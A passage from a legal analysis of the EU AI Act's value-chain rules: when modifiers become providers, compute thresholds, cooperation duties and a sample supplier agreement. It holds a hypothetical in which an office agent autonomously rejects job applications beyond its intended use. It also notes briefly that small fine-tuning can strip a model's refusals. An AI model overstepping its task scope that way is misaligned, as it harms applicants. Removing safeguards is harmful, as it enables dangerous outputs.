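If an exemption applies, the assistant has not become high-risk and the university is not its provider under Article 25(1)(c). The duty to document and register an exemption falls on providers, so it probably does not apply to the university. A short note explaining why the university relied on the exemption would still be useful if an authority asked.

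Schnurr's last case has no good answer yet. The assistant's provider adds planning and the ability to operate other software, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems. If a manager asks the agent to clear a backlog in a shared inbox that contains job applications, the agent might sort them by apparent quality and reject the weakest, even though nobody decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) a poor fit here because the high-risk use comes from the system's autonomous behaviour, not from a deliberate choice.

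The Commission's draft treats an agent's linked actions as one system only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. If the vendor advertised the agent for all office work and did not exclude recruitment, the draft's presumption makes the vendor the provider. If the vendor excluded recruitment clearly and consistently, the only other possible provider is the company, which can fairly argue that access to an inbox is not a purpose. There may then be no provider of a high-risk system for the first batch of rejections. The argument is much weaker once the company has seen the logs and let the agent continue. Until the Commission clarifies the point, companies should keep agents away from job applications and student records unless they have decided to accept a provider's duties.

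### When a modifier becomes a model provider

A company that fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on new data, may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, whatever it later uses the model for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the test for when this happens.

The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech is too narrow to qualify.

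A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model poses it if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

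Developers do not always publish that figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that fallback values apply if the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate it. They are one third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. These duties already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission's web page for the 2025 guidelines, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no revised version in April 2026. The Commission has said it will update the guidelines as technology and the market change, so a company near the threshold should check for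 a newer version.

A company that uses its modified model only in-house may still have these duties. Under recital 97, a company's own model is exempt only if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that searches the company's old meeting notes would normally be exempt, but one that ranks job applicants would not, even if no one outside the company uses it. There is no comparable exception for high-risk systems.

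### A worked example

A common estimate of training compute is:

**compute = 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes during training. For each token, each parameter takes roughly two operations to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust it. The formula leaves out some work, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning, but it is accurate enough for most fine-tuning.

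Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰.

The fine-tuning uses one five-thousandth of the threshold amount of compute. To exceed the threshold, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, which almost no recruitment firm could do.

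If the company could not know or estimate the original compute, a much lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations would apply, and the company would pass it with about 80 billion tokens. Training the model on 100 billion tokens of legal text (4.2 × 10²² operations) would therefore exceed the fallback threshold but reach only 2% of the threshold based on the original compute. Asking the developer for the original compute figure, or at least for the numbers of parameters and tokens, is worthwhile before a large training run.

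None of this affects the company's duties for the system. If the model fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens goes into a product that ranks job applicants, the product's maker has every duty of a high-risk provider, including the conformity assessment and the quality management system. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, a harmonised standard for quality management came out that month, but the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

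### Is compute a good measure?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, it reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and a list of capabilities would not be feasible. The one-third threshold also protects small companies. Many European businesses modify existing models, and a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that small modifications should not bring an undue burden.

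The main weakness of the compute threshold is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. That could plausibly be a significant change in risk, yet the modifier would not meet the compute criterion.

The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. In the worked example, the company could use up to 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations without becoming a model provider, although a company that trains a language model from scratch with a twentieth as many normally is one. The Commission can defend this by arguing that the original developer has already documented most of what the modified model can do. That argument is reasonable for documentation, but less so for new risks that the modification creates.

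The compute threshold gives modifiers uncertain protection. The Commission's FAQ suggests that they become providers only above one third, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will assess significant change case by case. A company that deliberately removes a model's safeguards could therefore become a provider even if it uses little compute.

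### What a fine-tuner becomes

The table uses the same 70-billion-parameter model. Training it on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the threshold.

| What the company does | Role for the model | Role for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on 1 billion tokens and sells a tool for writing advertisements | None | Provider of a system that is not high-risk |
| Fine-tunes on 1 billion tokens and sells a tool for ranking applicants | None | Provider of a high-risk system |
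| Trains on 6 trillion tokens and sells only the model | Provider, for the modification | None |
| Trains on 6 trillion tokens and ranks its own applicants | Provider, for the modification | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
| Trains on 6 trillion tokens and only searches old meeting notes | Normally none | Provider and deployer of a system that is not high-risk |
| Fine-tunes the model inside another company's high-risk system | Depends on compute | Provider if the change is a substantial modification |

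## Getting information and help from the initial provider and from suppliers

A new provider that did not build the system can seek help from the initial provider, under Article 25(2), and from the suppliers of the models, software and services inside the system, under Article 25(4).

### Help from the initial provider

The initial provider loses provider status only for "that specific AI system". When our payroll firm rebrands the CV-screening tool, the developer is still the provider of every copy it sells under its own name. It must keep the technical file for those copies anyway, so it has little basis for claiming that sharing the file is a great burden.

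Besides the general duty to help, which dates from 2024, the developer must now supply three specific items where relevant:

- Technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16. That article also covers matters such as the CE marking and the provider's address, on which the developer's files have no bearing. The aim is presumably to let the new provider check the technical requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.
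- Known limitations and failure modes. The developer need not look for new ones, but it can't keep quiet about an internal finding that the tool misreads foreign degrees.
- Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. "Targeted" suggests access for a particular test, not a copy of the source code.

For example, the retailer whose autumn retraining lowered women's shortlisting rate needs to run the new version of the tool on the vendor's fixed set of 2,000 test applications to reassess it. If those are real applications, they contain personal data, so the vendor may prefer to run the test itself or give the retailer access to a test environment, and either should be enough.

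Paragraph 2 sets no deadline or price for the help it requires. A vendor can probably charge for its staff's time, but a fee too high for the buyer to afford would be hard to reconcile with a duty to "closely cooperate". Buyers should settle the deadline and the fees in the purchase contract, while they still have some bargaining power.

The problem is harder when an employer repurposes an ordinary chat assistant, because the vendor never had to write the documentation that a high-risk system needs. It is unclear whether the vendor must now write it. "Making available" suggests handing over only what exists, but the vendor may have to fill the gaps if the information must be "sufficient to assess compliance". A vendor can avoid the question by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

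### The opt-out

Paragraph 2 does not apply if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Logically, this opt-out can only cover a change of purpose under Article 25(1)(c), because rebranding and substantial modification concern systems that are already high-risk. The vendor of a CV-screening tool, which is already high-risk, therefore cannot opt out. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the opt-out as also covering ordinary systems that become high-risk through substantial modification, but Article 25(1)(b) doesn't apply to such systems.

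The Act prescribes no form for the statement. Recital 86 refers to a provider that has "expressly excluded" the change, so silence or a general ban on unlawful use would not be enough. A careful vendor will refer to Article 6 or name the excluded uses, and put the statement in both the instructions and the terms of service. It will also keep its advertising consistent with the exclusion, because authorities might disregard the exclusion if the advertising contradicts it. The words "has clearly specified" suggest that the statement must come before the customer's change, so a vendor that first objects when the customer asks for documents is probably too late.

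The opt-out excludes all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that ends the initial provider's status as a provider. Read literally, it would leave a vendor that forbade high-risk use as a provider of the resulting high-risk system alongside its customer, while a vendor that said nothing would no longer be one. That would punish the more careful vendor. The rest of the opt-out sentence suggests a narrower meaning, because the only consequence it states is that the vendor has no duty to cooperate or hand over documentation. Recital 86 also supports the narrower reading. The customer should therefore be the only provider, with no right to help under paragraph 2. The Omnibus rewrote the opt-out sentence to mention cooperation as well as documentation, but did not fix this flaw.

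### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This assistance is based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a supplier need not invent a new test method to answer a request. Both the provider and the supplier are responsible for making the agreement and can usually be fined for failing to do so.

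The Omnibus added "AI model" to a list that already included AI systems. Schnurr had counted models as components before the amendment took effect, but a model developer could have disputed that until models were added to the list.

Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The maker of an open-source library for reading PDF files therefore doesn't have to sign an agreement with our CV-ranking start-up, but the developer of an open-weight language model does. Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from documenting them for companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk, so paragraph 4 may be the start-up's only claim to information. That claim is awkward to enforce if the start-up downloaded the files and the developer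 has never heard of it.

Other kinds of AI models, such as an open-source model that only transcribes speech, are probably exempt as components, although the exemption doesn't mention them. If models could never be components, there would be no need to exclude general-purpose ones from the exemption.

Paragraph 4 has no opt-out, so a developer's duties depend on the disputed question of whether a recruiting tool built through its API is a repurposed system or a new system with a component. A developer that has opted out owes nothing under paragraph 2 if the tool is a repurposed system, but if it supplied a component, it must sign an agreement under paragraph 4 whatever its terms of service exclude. Customers might argue that paragraph 4 also covers a repurposed chat assistant, as an "AI system" used in their own high-risk one. Authorities are unlikely to accept this argument because it would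 make the opt-out nearly worthless.

In the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. The reference to paragraph 3 looks like a numbering error for paragraph 4, because paragraph 3 determines when a manufacturer is the provider and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. Under Recital 88, suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets", and general trade secrets law applies in any case. Suppliers therefore probably have the same protection under paragraph 4 as under paragraph 2. They still can't use secrecy to justify providing nothing, because the agreement has to enable the provider to comply. In practice, they should provide help in a form that protects their secrets, such as test results instead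 of a dataset, or a test environment instead of the model's parameters.

### A sample agreement

Suppose a model developer trained the language model behind the start-up's CV-ranking tool, a cloud company hosts the model, and the start-up has a contract only with the cloud company. The draft below builds on the categories of information that Schnurr proposes for each article. The time limits are invented, except the six months for logs, which is the Act's minimum.

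| Clause | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| 1. Use | The start-up uses version 4 of the model to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The cloud company knows this and accepts it. |
| 2. Risk management (Article 9) | The cloud company states the model's intended purpose, the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that it knows of, its safeguards and the scope of its tests. |
| 3. Data (Article 10) | It describes the training, validation and test data separately, with their general content, quality checks, known gaps and the results of bias tests. |
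| 4. Logs (Article 12) | It records the time, model version and any filtering of each request, keeps these logs for six months and hands them over within five working days. |
| 5. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | It reports average performance, how it measured this, where results vary and what makes them worse. It discloses vulnerabilities in confidence and gives the start-up a test copy of the same version. |
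| 6. Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | It gives 60 days' notice before changing or retiring the version, and reports new risks within five working days. |
| 7. Serious incidents (Article 73) | It answers urgent questions within 24 hours and reports incidents involving the same model in other customers' systems. The start-up reports its own incidents in return. |
| 8. Failure to deliver | An independent auditor checks information that is too sensitive to share. If essential information is still missing, the start-up may leave without penalty, and the service continues for 90 days. |

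Clause 4 fills a gap because the Act requires a provider to keep only the logs it controls, which usually do not include those of a cloud-hosted model. Without the clause, the start-up might comply with the Act but be unable to explain why an applicant came last. Because the logs relate to real applicants, the parties also need data protection terms.

The deadline in clause 7 is short because the start-up's own deadlines are short. Article 73 normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, but only two days for a widespread infringement. That could include discrimination against applicants in several countries. As Schnurr points out, Article 73 doesn't oblige suppliers to help with the investigation, so the start-up has to rely on the agreement.

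The start-up should receive some of this information without asking for it. Clause 6 requires the cloud company to send notices of updates, because the start-up cannot ask about an update it doesn't know about. Logs and answers about a particular incident can wait until the start-up asks for them. Schnurr would let suppliers decline any request unrelated to a specific duty under the Act, and would allow broader requests about inputs that have a greater effect on the system's risks. On that basis, the start-up could ask a great deal about the model that ranks its applicants and very little about a commercial tool that converts their CVs to plain text.

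For clauses 2, 3 and 5, the obvious starting point is the documentation form in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories pledge to keep comprehensive, current documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The form covers every general-purpose model, whether or not anyone uses it for recruitment, so it will not contain figures on how fairly the model ranks nurses or accountants. The start-up has to produce those figures by testing its own finished product.

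Some items on the form are only for authorities. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a national authority checking a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to obtain these items from the model's developer. The authority may therefore know more about the model than the start-up responsible for the product.

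Schnurr suggests sending highly sensitive information directly to authorities more often, or to a trusted third party such as the auditor in clause 8. Using an auditor fits within the current Article 25(4) because the provider still receives the assurance. Sending information to an authority instead of the provider fits less easily, since the supplier owes its help to the provider, but Schnurr thinks official guidance could allow it.

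### Where the agreement fails

The cloud company cannot fulfil clause 3 from its own files because it did not train the model. It depends on the developer, which may have bought data from companies that the start-up could not name. The same problem arises when one company sells an assistant built on another's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot and OpenAI's GPT models. Schnurr notes that the assistant's provider may not have full access to information about the model.

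Services that a system calls only at runtime are even harder to cover by written agreement. If the start-up lets its tool search the web to check applicants' past employers, the tool may contact different services for each applicant, and their owners will not know that they are contributing to a hiring decision. Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible here. The open-source exemption usually doesn't help either, because a free service rarely comes with an open-source licence. The start-up can limit the tool to a fixed list of services whose terms it has checked and log what the tool retrieves from them. It can also remove the search function, which may be the better choice for ranking applicants.

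Even when the start-up knows its supplier, it may have no power to negotiate. A cloud company with thousands of customers will not discuss 60 days' notice with one of the smallest. But Article 25(4) requires only that the agreement be written, so the supplier's standard terms can satisfy it if they specify the necessary help. The start-up should compare those terms and the supplier's published documentation with each clause above, list what is missing and ask for it in writing. If the supplier refuses, the start-up has evidence that it tried, which should count in its favour when an authority considers a fine.

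Standard terms may also assign the parties' roles in advance. Unless' *EU AI Act compliance*, an appendix dated June 2026, names the software company Unless as the provider. That is convenient for a customer that uses the product as sold, but it would not protect one that gave the product a new, high-risk purpose, because the Act determines who the provider is.

### Every supplier, or only the direct ones?

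Read literally, Article 25(4) requires the start-up to sign an agreement with every supplier whose product ends up in its system. Under the alternative, which Schnurr prefers, the start-up would sign agreements only with its direct suppliers, and each of them would obtain what it needs from its own suppliers.

A chain of contracts is appealing in practice because it requires fewer agreements. In an invented example, the start-up has three direct suppliers, each of which depends on four others. If the start-up must deal with all of them, it needs 15 agreements, and 200 companies building on the same inputs need 3,000. In a chain, each company signs agreements with only the three direct suppliers, which rely on their 12 existing contracts with their own suppliers. The total for 200 companies is then 612.

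Recital 88 offers some support for the chain, because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". But the model developer owes the cloud company nothing under Article 25(4), because the cloud company is not the provider of a high-risk system. Information passes between them only if their contract requires it. The cloud company's promise to answer the provider within 24 hours is of little use if the developer has ten days to reply to the cloud company. Schnurr acknowledges this gap and asks for official guidance on it.

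Schnurr also proposes that Article 25(4) bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider "concerning that system". A supplier could rule out high-risk uses by saying so clearly, unless its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of such a use and had accepted it. Clause 1 of the sample agreement would remove any doubt on this point.

This is a reasonable answer for a mapping or search service that an agent happens to call. Without some limit, rules meant for high-risk systems could spread to much of the digital economy, and suppliers might stop selling to companies in medicine or recruitment. The answer is less convincing for general-purpose models. It would release a developer whose model is supplied through a cloud company, even though the developer knows most about the training data and the Omnibus has just expressly named model suppliers. It would also reward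 suppliers for not asking what their customers are building.

As with Schnurr's paper on substantial modification, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft hosts other companies' models for its customers and could benefit from a narrower duty. But the proposed chain would also burden hosts with collecting information from the developers.

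Smaller firms have the opposite concern, that larger companies will use contracts to push duties onto them. A bank might send a ten-person data-labelling business a standard agreement that allows unlimited audits and makes the business pay the bank's fines. Article 25(4) requires the business to share necessary information but not to accept those terms, though it may have to accept them to keep the customer. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a separate article that would have made unfair terms imposed on small firms and start-ups non-binding on them, but the final Act left it out. Schnurr accepts that unequal power may prevent the parties from resolving every issue by agreement, and suggests official guidance and, in some cases, mechanisms beyond contracts.

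A fairer rule might bind both direct suppliers and the developers of general-purpose models, whether or not those developers have a contract with the provider. There are few such developers and they already keep documentation, so the extra burden would be modest.

### Official templates and guidelines

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, free of charge, for agreements under Article 25(4). It does not appear to have published any, even as a draft, or announced that it has started work on them. The terms can cover contracts for "tools, services, components or processes". The Omnibus did not add AI models to that list, and the 2024 recital reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 90* has the same four items. The omission should matter little in practice, since a model can count as a component and nobody has to use the terms. But a model developer that disliked them could argue that they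 were not meant for its contracts.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*, reported in September 2025 that the AI Office had told member states it would issue separate guidelines on high-risk classification and on the duties of companies along the value chain. The Commission's list of planned guidance, in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes the value chain guidelines, but they are still outstanding. Another item on the list, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, has reached public consultation.

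The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, but sets no deadline for the guidelines on Article 25. The Commission could publish the latter after companies have signed the contracts they will rely on in December 2027, so those contracts should allow either side to reopen the terms when the guidelines come out. The guidelines will not be binding, but under the amended Article 99(1) member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties.

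The missing model terms are different from the EU's existing clauses for public buyers. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public bodies that buy AI, and it does not represent the Commission's official position. A city council could use it when buying the start-up's product, whereas Article 25(4) concerns what the start-up obtains from the cloud company. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends the clauses to private companies too. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, finds little useful guidance in them, for instance on accuracy and robustness. The clauses are mainly useful to the start-up for showing what public customers will demand, so that it can obtain matching promises from its own suppliers.

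SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, offers a closer private template. Its *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (October 2024) include a clause on third-party suppliers to providers. The template predates the amendment of Article 25, so anyone using it needs to check it against the amended text and make sure it covers AI models.
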